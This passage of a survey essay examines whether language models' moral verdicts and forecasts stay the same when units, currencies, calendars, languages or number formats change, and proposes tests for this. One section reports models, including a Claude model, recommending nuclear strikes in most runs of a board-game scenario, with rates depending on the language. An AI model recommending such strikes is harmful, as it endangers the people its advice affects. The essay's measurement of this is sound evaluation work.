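The experiment on sacrifices also showed the dilemmas as pictures, which is close to a test of invariance. The models responded much less to the numbers when they saw pictures, but this may be because they miscounted the people in them.

A small addition to a moral question can change the verdict. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a dilemma over whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. Mentioning "sleepless nights and anxiety" completely reversed the preference of some GPT-4 and Claude models. A tester who replaces "0.2% of the workers" with "four workers and their families" would change the unit and also add this kind of content.

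### Why the language has to stay the same

Changing the language of a prompt can change a model's moral decisions even when the facts stay the same. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 93% of runs in English but 17% in Japanese. Five of the models launched in nearly every run regardless of language.

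In a follow-up, Touchent separated the prompt's language from the language Claude had to reason in. The table shows how often Claude launched when its side was already winning.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

The language of the reasoning made the larger difference. A poor translation can't explain the fall from 93% to 37%, because both figures come from the same English prompt. But the instruction to reason in a particular language also had an effect, since without it Claude launched in only 40% of English runs of this scenario.

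In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) found differences between languages in more ordinary dilemmas. They compared the verdicts of 13 open models with those of native speakers of six languages, using a score on which 1 is perfect agreement. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

A test of whether currency changes a model's moral judgments therefore has to use one language throughout. Writing every prompt in English may not be enough, because rupees or Devanagari digits might lead the model to reason in Hindi. The tester should also check the language of the reasoning, where it is visible.

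### A moral test that changes only the unit

A suitable dilemma would have a cost and a harm that a tester can restate exactly. Suppose a mining company in India declines to spend 400,000 dollars a year on equipment that would prevent serious injuries to 4 of its 2,000 miners each year. The tester asks the model whether this is wrong.

| Version | Cost per year | Injuries prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
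| Original | 400,000 dollars | 4 of the 2,000 miners |
| Smaller unit | 40,000,000 cents | 4 of the 2,000 miners |
| Currency | 36,000,000 rupees | 4 of the 2,000 miners |
| Percentage | 400,000 dollars | 0.2% of the 2,000 miners |
| Rate | 400,000 dollars | 2 per 1,000 of the 2,000 miners |
| Larger stakes | 400,000 dollars | 40 of the 2,000 miners |

The first five versions should get the same verdict. The last should get a harsher one, which makes it possible to detect a model that ignores the numbers. Every version should state the exchange rate of 90 rupees to the dollar and the currency the company earns in, so that the choice of currency adds no information. Invented currencies of equal value, such as those in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), would also avoid hints about the country.

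If models have a face-value effect, the equipment will seem more expensive in rupees, and they will excuse the company more readily. Testers could measure this by raising the cost until a model calls the refusal wrong only half the time. If that happens at *T*(dollars) in one version and *T*(rupees) in the other, the ratio

*r* = *T*(rupees) / (90 × *T*(dollars))

should be 1. A model that switched at 500,000 dollars but at 36 million rupees, which is only 400,000 dollars, would have a ratio of 0.8. It would expect the company to spend 20% less on safety just because the cost was in rupees.

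As in other invariance tests, each version needs its own conversation, repeated runs and a paraphrase that leaves the numbers unchanged. Some runs should also show two possible safety measures side by side, because the unit effect is strongest in people when they compare options this way. If the model rates how wrong the refusal is, a scale from 0 to 10 seems safer than one from −5 to 5. Jo and colleagues cite research in which people took the lowest point on a scale to mean the opposite of a quality when the scale included negative numbers, and the absence of that quality when it didn't.

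Finally, the tester can check for conversion errors by asking, in a separate conversation, for the cost in dollars and the number of miners.

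## Do forecasts change when deadlines and quantities are restated?

Language models often give a different probability when someone rewords a forecasting question. It is less clear whether they do so when only the deadline's format or the unit changes, because direct tests are hard to find. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that combine language models with web search as competitive with expert human forecasters, but still prone to forecasts that contradict one another.

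### Which forecasts should stay the same

A probability should stay the same if the event and the deadline do. If the shopkeeper has a 90% chance of repaying the loan by 31 March 2027, the chance is also 90% when the deadline is written as "2027-03-31", "the end of India's fiscal year 2026–27", or "23 Shawwal 1448" on a calendar where that is the same day. But a Hijri day traditionally runs from sunset to sunset, so 23 Shawwal would end several hours before midnight on 31 March. A careful tester therefore also gives a time.

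Forecasts of quantities have units, so they should be equivariant, but this depends on the kind of forecast requested. Let *X* be the unknown quantity, *m* its median and *h* an increasing conversion. *X* is below *m* exactly when *h*(*X*) is below *h*(*m*), so *h*(*m*) is the median of the converted quantity. A forecaster whose median for a flood is 2 metres should therefore give a median of 200 centimetres when asked about the same flood in centimetres.

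The mean of *h*(*X*), however, is sure to equal *h* of the mean only if the conversion has the form *a* + *bx*, as it does from metres to feet or from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Converting miles per gallon to gallons per mile does not have this form. If a new van is equally likely to do 10 or 50 miles per US gallon, the mean is 30 miles per gallon. In gallons per mile, the two outcomes are 0.1 and 0.02, and their mean is 0.06, which corresponds to about 16.7 miles per gallon.

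Both answers are correct. The first is the van's average distance per gallon, and the second reflects its average fuel use per mile. Europeans usually measure litres per 100 kilometres, so a German who asks for the mean should be told 14.1 litres, or 16.7 miles per gallon. A model that converted the American's 30 miles per gallon would give 7.8 litres, which is 44% too low.

The median avoids this problem. If 25 miles per gallon is a third, equally likely possibility, the median is 25 miles per gallon or 0.04 gallons per mile, which are the same fuel economy. The conversion reverses the order of the values but leaves the middle one in the middle. Other percentiles swap places, so the 90th percentile in miles per gallon becomes the 10th in gallons per mile.

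If a tester asks for a "best estimate", the model may give a mean, which can legitimately differ between units. Asking for a median, or for the chance that the quantity exceeds a stated threshold, is safer.

### Forecasts in another currency

Currencies are harder because nobody knows the future exchange rate. Suppose a dollar will buy either 80 or 100 rupees in a year's time, with equal chances. The mean is 90 rupees to the dollar. A rupee will then buy either 0.0125 or 0.01 dollars. The mean of those is 0.01125 dollars, which is equivalent to 88.9 rupees to the dollar. If today's rate is 89.5, a forecaster can correctly expect the dollar to gain 0.6% against the rupee and the rupee to gain 0.7% against the dollar. This is Siegel's paradox, which the economist Jeremy Siegel described in 1972. It arises for the same reason as the difference in the van's mean fuel economy.

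Any forecast of a future sum in another currency includes a forecast of the exchange rate. Suppose a shopkeeper is certain to take 9 million rupees next year, and the exchange rate is equally likely to be 80 or 100 rupees to the dollar. The takings will be either $112,500 or $90,000, with a mean of $101,250. Dividing 9 million by the mean rate of 90 would give $100,000.

Probabilities can change too. The takings are certain to reach 9 million rupees but have only a 50% chance of reaching 100,000 dollars, because these are different events. To ask the same question in both currencies, a tester has to fix the rate in the prompt, for instance by saying that all sums use 90 rupees to the dollar whatever the market rate turns out to be.

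### Betting against an inconsistent forecaster

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2025) measures inconsistency by how much someone could win by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a model gives an event a 40% chance when the deadline is a Gregorian date and 55% when it is the equivalent Hijri date. If each forecast is the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens, a trader could buy one ticket for 40 cents, sell another for 55 cents and keep 15 cents whether or not the event happens.

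If the prices never moved, the trader could repeat this forever, and even a tiny inconsistency would be worth an unlimited sum. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume a market in which trades move the price. A trader who moves it from *p*₀ to *p* earns log *p* − log *p*₀ dollars if the event happens and log(1 − *p*) − log(1 − *p*₀) if it doesn't. Moving both of the model's prices to *p* earns

2 log *p* − log 0.40 − log 0.55 if the event happens, and

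2 log(1 − *p*) − log 0.60 − log 0.45 if it doesn't.

The trader's guaranteed profit is the smaller of these two amounts. It is largest when they are equal, which happens when *p* is 47.4%, and the trader then earns 2.3 cents either way. For any two forecasts *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same event, the guaranteed profit is

*V* = −2 log(√(*p*₁*p*₂) + √((1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂))).

A pair of forecasts fails the check if *V* is at least 0.01. Forecasts of 40% and 55% fail clearly, while 50% and 60% only just fail. The same gap gives a higher *V* when the probabilities are very small or very large. Forecasts of 1% and 5% give a *V* of 0.016, about ten times the value for 50% and 54%. This suits a lender, for whom a fivefold difference in the chance of default matters more than a small difference near even odds.

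Paleka and colleagues tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, with ten kinds of consistency check. One check compared a model's forecasts for a question and a paraphrase of it. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed this check on 56% of the pairs from forecasting websites and 53% of those from news stories. GPT-4o-mini, which gave its forecasts without written reasoning, failed on 27% of the news pairs, so reasoning did not guarantee consistency.

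The experiment didn't test date formats, because every prompt gave the resolution date as year, month and day. It also had no baseline for how much forecasts vary when the same prompt is repeated, and this variation can be large. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), two runs of a small forecasting model on the same questions differed by an average of 6 percentage points, and 12% of the predictions flipped, even though each forecast was the median of five samples. Variation of that size could cause some of the failures in a paraphrase test.

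Noise between repeated runs is not always so prominent. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance was between responses and only about 4% was between repeated runs. The 4% share also depends on how much the responses differ, so it isn't directly comparable with an average change of 6 points.

### Are newer forecasters more consistent?

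Studies differ on how much changes to the prompt affect forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which used the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, found that calibration stayed stable when the prompt varied. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The study also found that most models could identify which outcomes excluded or implied one another, and called both abilities "already reliable and largely mature". By contrast, *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that forecasting ability varied sharply with how the prompt framed the question.

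These findings don't necessarily conflict. Calibration, like overall accuracy, can stay the same while individual forecasts rise and fall.

Yuan and colleagues tested a newer system, GPT-5.1 with web search, on 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026. They wrote related questions for each one and checked three rules:

- The chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%.
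- The chances of a complete set of outcomes that exclude one another must also add up to 100%.
- If one event implies another, it can't be the more likely of the two. For example, a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%.

The system often broke all three rules. Its squared error on the first was 0.047, equivalent to every pair of probabilities missing a total of 100% by about 22 points. Yuan and colleagues then trained a second model to read the system's reasoning on all the related questions and revise the forecasts together, which reduced the violations by 82–90%. Averaging ten runs of the original system reduced them by only about 42–53%. Random variation therefore seems to explain a good part of the inconsistency, but not all.

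The study didn't include paraphrases or changes of format. Its third rule would still be useful for testing forecasts across calendars, because it applies even when two deadlines are not equivalent. Ten Hijri years end before ten Gregorian years that start on the same day, so a model should never give an event a higher chance of happening within ten Hijri years than within ten Gregorian years.

### Does consistency go with accuracy?

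Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate, which would let a tester identify good forecasters before the outcomes are known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table gives the correlation between forecasters' Brier scores and their inconsistency, so a positive number means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

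| Check | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions from news stories |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Results on the paraphrase check, the closest check to a change of format, were only weakly correlated with accuracy on the news questions. The comparison included few forecasters, and some of the correlation may exist because better models do better on both the check and the questions.

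Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. The researchers combined GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for each question and its paraphrase, and repeated the process four times. The share of paraphrase pairs that failed the consistency check dropped from 27% to 3%, and the Brier score improved slightly, from 0.185 to 0.175. When they did the same with questions and their opposites, failures dropped from 43% to 9%, but the Brier score worsened to 0.201. A forecaster can pass both checks without being accurate, for example by answering 50% to every question.

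The researcher Caspar Oesterheld has looked for a similar link in questions that have no agreed answer. In a preliminary experiment, models rated critiques of arguments, and then rated 398 versions with slightly different wording. For each pair, Oesterheld estimated the squared difference between the model's average ratings:

(*x̄* − *ȳ*)² − (*s*²ₓ + *s*²ᵧ)/*n*,

where *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages over *n* runs of each version and *s*² is the variance between runs. The second term removes the difference that repeat noise alone would produce. Oesterheld then divided by how much the model's ratings varied across all critiques, so a model couldn't score well by rating everything the same.

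Across 32 models, the less consistent ones made more errors in ranking the critiques, but the correlation was only 0.38, or 0.19 with one extreme model included. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent. A second test varied the instructions and temperature within each model, which is more relevant to whether training for consistency would improve judgment. The correlation was 0.24 for GPT-5 Nano and close to zero for Claude 3 Haiku. These were ratings rather than forecasts, but they also suggest that agreement between rewordings is a weak guide to the quality of a judgment.

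### A different date is not a restated date

Economists often test a forecasting model on the past, for example by having it predict interest rates from the data available in 2005. A language model may have been trained on text that reveals what happened, so researchers tell it to ignore everything after a cut-off date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether models can do this.

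One prompt gave the date as 15 May 2005 and told the model to use no outside knowledge from after 15 May 2002. It listed the US interest rate (3.0%), economic growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%), and asked for the interest rate a year later. A second prompt kept the same figures and cut-off but changed the date to 15 February 2030. If the model uses no knowledge from after the cut-off, the two sets of forecasts should be similar.

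The researchers tested Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 80 dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version of the prompt. All three models gave different forecasts for interest rates, inflation and growth when the date in the prompt changed. The differences were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given figures from November 2008 and the real date, the models usually identified the start of a recession. When the date was changed to 2030, they expressed more concern about inflation. Kimi often mentioned events from after the cut-off, while DeepSeek's explanations often showed no obvious use of later knowledge, even though its forecasts changed too.

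This is not a failure of representation invariance, because 2005 and 2030 are different years. Without the instruction to ignore later knowledge, a good forecaster should give different answers. Even with that instruction, the forecasts should match only if the economy works the same way in both years. Eliseev and Seleznev partly checked this assumption by comparing forecasts for various future dates. Those forecasts differed much less in most cases, although some of Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month.

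A true restatement would write 15 May 2005 as "2005-05-15" or as its Hijri equivalent. Such a test should still ask only about events after the model's training. A Gregorian date might help a model remember a past event, such as the 2008 crisis, when a Hijri date does not, and the forecasts would then differ because of memory rather than judgment.

### Dates and delays

People are more patient when they see calendar dates instead of lengths of time. In *Four Score and Seven Years from Now*, Read, Frederick and colleagues (2005) asked students to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. In one choice, some students saw £370 on 26 September 2003 or £450 on 25 June 2004, while others saw the waits as 4 and 13 months, or as 17 and 56 weeks. The table shows how often they chose the larger sum.

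| Experiment | Dates | Delays | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary money | 59% | 27% in months, 19% in weeks | – |
| Two participants paid for real | 65% | 22% | – |
| Imaginary money, longer waits | 40% | 19% | 21% |

In the first experiment, the dates fell about two weeks earlier than the delays implied, but the gap between the payments was the same. Read and colleagues argue that the earlier dates should, if anything, have made the students who saw them less patient. When people saw both the date and the delay, they chose much as if they had seen only the delay.

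One explanation is that a wait seems shorter when it is given as an end date. Bröder and Krauß (2026), in *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting*, asked people to decide quickly which of two periods was shorter, such as "21 days" or "January 29". In one study, people judged a period given as an end date to be about 17% shorter, on average, than the same period given in days. In another, the average difference was about 7%. If models have learned this tendency, they might assign a higher probability to an event happening "within 116 days" than "by 31 March", because the first seems to allow more time.

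Existing studies of models' patience don't appear to test whether restating a delay changes a model's choice. *EconEvals* (2025) offers models 100 dollars now or another sum after a delay of one month to five years. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes a choice between 100 dollars "today" and 110 dollars "tomorrow". *Sparks of Rationality* varies the amounts and the delays but keeps the same template. None of these compares a delay with the equivalent date.

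*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* compares the models' discount rates, which were below 0.005, with a human benchmark of about 0.013. In the usual formula, a sum *A* received after *D* days is worth *A*/(1 + *kD*) today, where *k* is the discount rate. So 100 dollars received in 100 days is worth about 43 dollars today at the human rate and about 67 dollars or more at the models' rates.

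The same paper tested whether 30 models could respect a deadline. The models chose between $20,000 in 6 months and a much larger sum in 10 years. When the money had to arrive within one to five years, only the $20,000 met the deadline. Qwen3-4B still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options, while several leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

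### How to test a deadline

Forecasting benchmarks may leave out the variation in wording needed to test whether restating a deadline changes a forecast. The instructions for an AI question writer in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) recommend "before" a specific date and advise against "the next" anything. This makes questions clearer, but a benchmark written this way can't show how a model responds when a user asks about "the next 90 days".

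Researchers could test this directly by asking a model whether the Reserve Bank of India will cut its main interest rate by a certain date, and writing that date in several ways, including in the Hijri calendar. A Hijri day ends at sunset, but the bank announces its decisions in the daytime, so the difference wouldn't change which announcements count.

| Version | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Date | by 31 March 2027 |
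| Delay | within 116 days of 5 December 2026 |
| Fiscal year | by the end of the Indian government's fiscal year 2026–27 |
| Hijri date | by 23 Shawwal 1448, on a calendar that the prompt names |
| Later deadline | by 30 June 2027 |

The first four versions should get the same probability, and the last should get an equal or higher one. "Within 116 days" needs a starting date because a model without today's date can't calculate when that period ends. It might count from some point near the end of its training data and forecast a period that is already over.

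Web search could also distort the results. A forecasting system usually bases its search queries on the question's wording, so "fiscal year 2026–27" and "31 March 2027" may bring up different articles. Giving the model the same articles with every version would show whether the deadline's format affects the forecast directly. A second experiment with search would show how much difference users would see in practice.

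The tester should compare *V* between versions with *V* between repeated runs of one version. The average difference in probability would also show whether delays raise forecasts, as the human results suggest.

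## Why does the way a number is written affect the answer?

Judging the shopkeeper's loan from a sum in rupees can involve reading the digits, recognising the currency, converting the sum or comparing it with something familiar, and deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A model may skip some of these stages or go through them in a different order, but a change of format could alter the answer at any of them. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, distinguishes more broadly between failing to connect a written number with its value and failing to carry out a calculation. Both kinds of failure appear below.

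Some of the evidence is causal, because researchers changed one thing and observed what happened to the answer. The rest is correlational and could have other explanations. Most of the evidence comes from small models, because researchers can't inspect the internals of the leading commercial ones.

### Splitting digits into tokens

Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. These groups don't line up with the thousands and millions. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B the same text with the digits grouped from the right, as 8, 492, 079 and 913. This change alone raised its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

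Users can't normally choose how a number is split into tokens, but they can force the same grouping by typing commas. In *Tokenization counts* (2024), adding commas raised arithmetic accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%. Typing 8,492,079,913 instead of 8492079913 may therefore produce a better answer.

How text is split into tokens matters less for tasks other than arithmetic on long numbers. When Zheng and colleagues split the text of 20 benchmarks at random, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% of its usual performance and Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4%.

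How a model's answer is split into tokens may matter more than how the question is split. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small models from scratch to add three-digit numbers. They varied the input and output formats separately, using either one token per number or one token per digit. Models that wrote the answer digit by digit learned quickly and reliably with either input format. Models that wrote it as one token did not, probably because they had to work out all three digits at once and got no credit in training for getting two of the three right.

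How the input numbers were split still made some difference. Among the best models that wrote single-token answers, those that read separate digits got 98.9% of sums right, compared with 85.3% for those that read whole numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) also found that tokenization mattered in a controlled experiment on six-digit addition. Models that received numbers in groups of three digits learned an internal code for properties such as whether a number is odd or even, while models that received most numbers as single tokens did not.

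These results may help explain why models did so badly with unfamiliar digits in the tests by Reddy and colleagues, which required an answer in the same script as the question. Changing the script therefore changed the output tokens as well as the input. But tokenization can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only large model in those tests that split numbers into single digits, and it did worst. The small models that wrote single digits did best, but Baeumel and colleagues had made the task easier by writing numbers backwards, units first, so that each digit depended only on those already available. Reddy and colleagues regard tokenization as one of several interacting causes. They found that accuracy fell as tokens per digit rose, but this is a correlation across scripts, which also differ in how often they appear in training text.

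### Common and uncommon digits

Small digits are more common than large ones in ordinary text. By Benford's law, the chance that a number starts with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found this pattern in a large public collection of training text. They then gave six open models problems whose correct answers used all ten digits equally often. Mistral 7B wrote too many small digits, and the first wrong digit in its incorrect answers was even more likely to be small.

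The researchers traced the bias to a small group of neurons, units inside the model, that favoured particular digits. Switching these off reduced the bias and corrected some of the answers, which is evidence that these neurons contribute to the bias. The link with training text is only a correlation, and the text that Shao and colleagues analysed was not Mistral's own training text.

A bias towards small digits could make a model's answers inconsistent when a conversion changes the digits. An answer of 100 dollars starts with a 1, but at 90 rupees to the dollar it becomes 9,000 rupees, which starts with a 9. Converting metres to centimetres only moves the decimal point, so this bias should affect both versions about equally. It therefore can't explain much of the trouble models have with metric units.

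The frequency of dollar figures in training text may also explain why models recall a country's GDP best in dollars. Researchers could test whether this frequency is the cause by training otherwise identical models on text in which a different currency is the most common.

### Spaces, capitals and unstable states

Each layer of a model turns the tokens into lists of numbers, which form the model's internal state. In *When Format Changes Meaning*, Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested whether small format changes disturb this state. They wrote each question in eight formats that differed only in spaces and capital letters, such as "Question:" and "QUESTION:".

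In Llama 3.1 8B, formats that differed more produced internal states that were further apart, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.92 depending on the task. When the states were further apart, the answers agreed less often (correlations of −0.31 to −0.64). The relationship was strongest in the middle layers.

According to Kang and colleagues, format disturbs the model's internal state, which then causes inconsistent answers. Their evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a change of format could affect the state and the answer separately. They also reported correlations from the layers where they were strongest, which makes the correlations look larger. A better test would insert the internal state from one format while the model processes another, and check whether the answer changes to match.

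The study didn't change any units. Its most useful result for judgments may be that Llama was usually less consistent when it was less confident. Confidence and consistency had correlations of 0.30 to 0.67 in 13 of 17 settings. If the same is true of loan decisions, a new format will change the verdict mostly on borderline applications.

### Recognising the unit

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The models had to answer immediately.

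In tests on the smallest model, long names such as "centimeter" tended to give higher accuracy than short ones such as "cm", although not in every setting. The researchers varied the names directly, so this is an experimental effect, but its cause is unclear. The tokenizers split the long forms of cm, km and kg in two, but not the short forms, so extra splitting can't explain why short names did worse. Short names may do worse because they are more ambiguous. For example, "m" can mean metres, minutes or millions.

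### Converting with the wrong value

A model that recognises a unit may still use the wrong conversion. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models would use a value given in the prompt when it contradicted one they had memorised. One prompt redefined a minute as 100 seconds and asked how many seconds a runner would take to cover 42 kilometres at 170 metres per minute. The answer is about 24,700 seconds under the new definition and 14,800 under the usual one. The researchers called an answer anchored if it matched the usual definition.

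Anchoring was common and often increased with model size. The table shows how often it occurred on the hardest questions when the prompt swapped one physical or mathematical constant for another of a very different size, such as π for Planck's constant.

| Model | Anchored answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 20% |
| Llama 70B | 33% |
| Llama 405B | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 73% |

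Asking the models to reason step by step did not prevent anchoring. Anchoring was less common for units than for constants, but larger models were again more prone to it.

The researchers controlled the values in the prompt, so this is direct evidence that memorised values can override them. The size of the effect is less certain, because each percentage in the table is based on only 15 questions and some of those were poor tests. One redefined π and then asked for the Earth's surface area, which doesn't depend on the value given to π. A larger model that gave the real area may have understood the question better than its score suggests.

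With currencies, a model may use an exchange rate it learned in training instead of the one in the prompt. If the prompt gives 90 rupees to the dollar but the model uses 83, it will value the shopkeeper's 450,000 rupees at about 5,420 dollars instead of 5,000. Stringli and colleagues didn't test exchange rates, and a rate of 90 is much more plausible than a 100-second minute.

Other conversion errors have no obvious source in memory. Most of Mistral Small 4's unit errors were off by an exact power of ten, but Atta-Duncan cautions that we can't tell from the answers alone what happened inside the model.

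### Comparing without converting

Sasaki and colleagues found signs that models often compare two quantities without first putting them in the same unit. If the quantities have the numbers *r*₁ and *r*₂ and units of size *s*₁ and *s*₂, the first is larger when

log(*r*₁/*r*₂) + log(*s*₁/*s*₂) > 0.

The first term compares the numbers and the second compares the units. Rewriting one of the quantities changes both terms but not their sum, as the table shows with base-10 logarithms.

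| Comparison | Numbers | Units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 cm and 1.2 m | 1.96 | −2.00 | −0.04 |
| 110 cm and 120 cm | −0.04 | 0 | −0.04 |

A model that combined the number and unit exactly would treat 110 cm versus 1.2 m the same as 110 cm versus 120 cm. The models seemed to rely instead on rough cues, mainly which number was larger and which unit was larger. These cues conflict for 110 cm and 1.2 m, because 110 is the larger number but the metre is the larger unit. For 110 cm and 120 cm, the units are the same and comparing the numbers gives the right answer. Rewriting 1.2 m as 120 cm could therefore change the model's answer.

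All seven models were accurate when the quantities were far apart and much less accurate when they were close. For pairs of metric lengths that differed by less than a factor of about 1.6, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in how strongly Qwen3 4B preferred one answer. Which number was larger and which unit was larger together explained 76%.

Sasaki and colleagues also tested whether this correlation is causal by changing the models' internal state. They replaced the parts that tracked the differences in number and unit with the corresponding parts from other prompts, and the models' answers changed as the two cues predicted. Replacing the parts that tracked each quantity's size on a common scale was less effective. The cues therefore affect the answer, although the researchers don't rule out that the models also do some exact conversion.

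Comparisons between metric and imperial units tended to be harder than those within one system. This could matter when a patient weighs 131 pounds and the dose changes at 60 kilograms. The patient weighs 59.4 kilograms, just under the limit, but the number 131 is much larger than 60.

A model can also contain the information it needs and fail to use it. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation and the other in ordinary notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Seven open models with 7 or 8 billion weights answered correctly 50–70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to pick the larger number. The probe was right 93–99% of the time.

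A probe can detect the information in a model but can't show that the model uses it. To look for a causal link, Yuchi and colleagues trained the models on the task, which raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%. Training that also improved the internal comparison raised it to 95%, though one model did slightly worse. GPT-4.1 scored 94% without this training, so the gap between the internal state and the answer may be mainly a weakness of small models.

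### Copied habits or failed computation?

A biased judgment could come from one of these failures or from a human habit the model copied from its training text. People, for example, tend to think a difference is bigger when it is expressed in a smaller unit. A model that gives too much weight to which number is larger would make the same mistake without copying anyone, so a resemblance to human bias does not prove copying.

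Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, investigated when models acquire such biases. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and responses. The researchers fine-tuned each of two models on the other's examples. Across 32 biases, the results depended more on pretraining than on the fine-tuning examples. This is causal evidence about when the biases arise, and it fits the copying account because a model encounters most human writing in pretraining. But a model also learns most of its arithmetic then, and the two models differed in design as well as in training text.

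*Mimicry without understanding*, an August 2026 study of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B, shows copying more directly. The models were told that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, were equal in value but that people preferred one, for example by choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. Because the currencies were equal, the lottery was always worth 10 units of either one.

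When the sure amount was also 10, 37.5% of the runs matched the human preference, with the sure amount chosen in the popular currency but not in the other. This broke a tie at no cost. When the sure amount was only 5, 17.0% of the runs still showed this pattern, which meant giving up half the money.

In a second experiment, the prompt said that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. This isn't evidence that they preferred Tenits, because they may have chosen them only because there were more. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o's explanations always included the inference that people preferred them.

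These experiments show that models can copy a preference for a currency even when the prompt says it has no basis in value. But the preference came from the prompt rather than from training text, and the models didn't have to convert between currencies. The results therefore can't show whether a model that judges a rupee loan harshly has copied a habit from its training text or converted the amount incorrectly. Three tests could help distinguish these causes.

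| Test | If the model copies a habit | If a computation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Use a rate of 87.3 rupees to the dollar instead of 100 | The bias changes little | The bias grows |
| Count only the runs in which the model converts correctly | The bias remains | The bias mostly disappears |
| Remove examples of the habit from the training text | The bias shrinks | The bias remains |

When only the unit changes, failed computation is currently the better-supported explanation, because researchers have observed such failures directly. This explanation works less well for the success and failure wordings that Zhang and colleagues compared, because converting one to the other is so easy.

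### Does longer reasoning remove the effect?

Reasoning at length often fixes conversion errors. It removed most of the gap between currencies for the largest models that Bui and colleagues tested. Sasaki and colleagues found that a reasoning version of Qwen3 4B often converted the units explicitly and sometimes checked the conversion in both directions. But reasoning doesn't always make answers more consistent. When Kang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to reason through one set of common-sense questions, the share of questions it answered differently across the eight formats rose from 10% to 25%.

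A mistake in the reasoning can also pass unnoticed into the answer. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted errors in models' reasoning to see whether the models would recover. They often caught arithmetic errors but tended to carry unit errors through without comment. In one case GPT-4o mini accepted a wrong intermediate value and answered 9,600 seconds, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large were mostly unaffected. Some apparent failures may have been harmless, because many questions didn't specify a unit for the answer.

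Such errors are especially hard to notice in judgments. An answer of 3,630 metres for 11 short boards looks wrong, but a verdict of "too risky" contains no number that would reveal a bad conversion. A correct conversion does not guarantee an unbiased verdict either, since even the reasoning models in Zhang and colleagues' test often changed their advice.

When a model shows its reasoning, a tester can check the conversion and then alter it. Suppose a model correctly writes that 450,000 rupees is 5,000 dollars and approves the loan. The tester changes the figure in the reasoning to 500,000 dollars and lets the model continue. If the model neither corrects the figure nor reconsiders the loan, its verdict probably didn't depend on the conversion.

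## Can models be made invariant?

Software can make a system invariant to many exact conversions by rewriting every question in one standard form before the model reads it. Making the model itself invariant is harder. Training on several versions of each question has helped, but unevenly, and no published study appears to have trained a model to give the same judgments across units, currencies, calendars or numeral scripts. The training experiments mostly used paraphrases, punctuation changes or misleading hints.

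### Rewriting every question into one form

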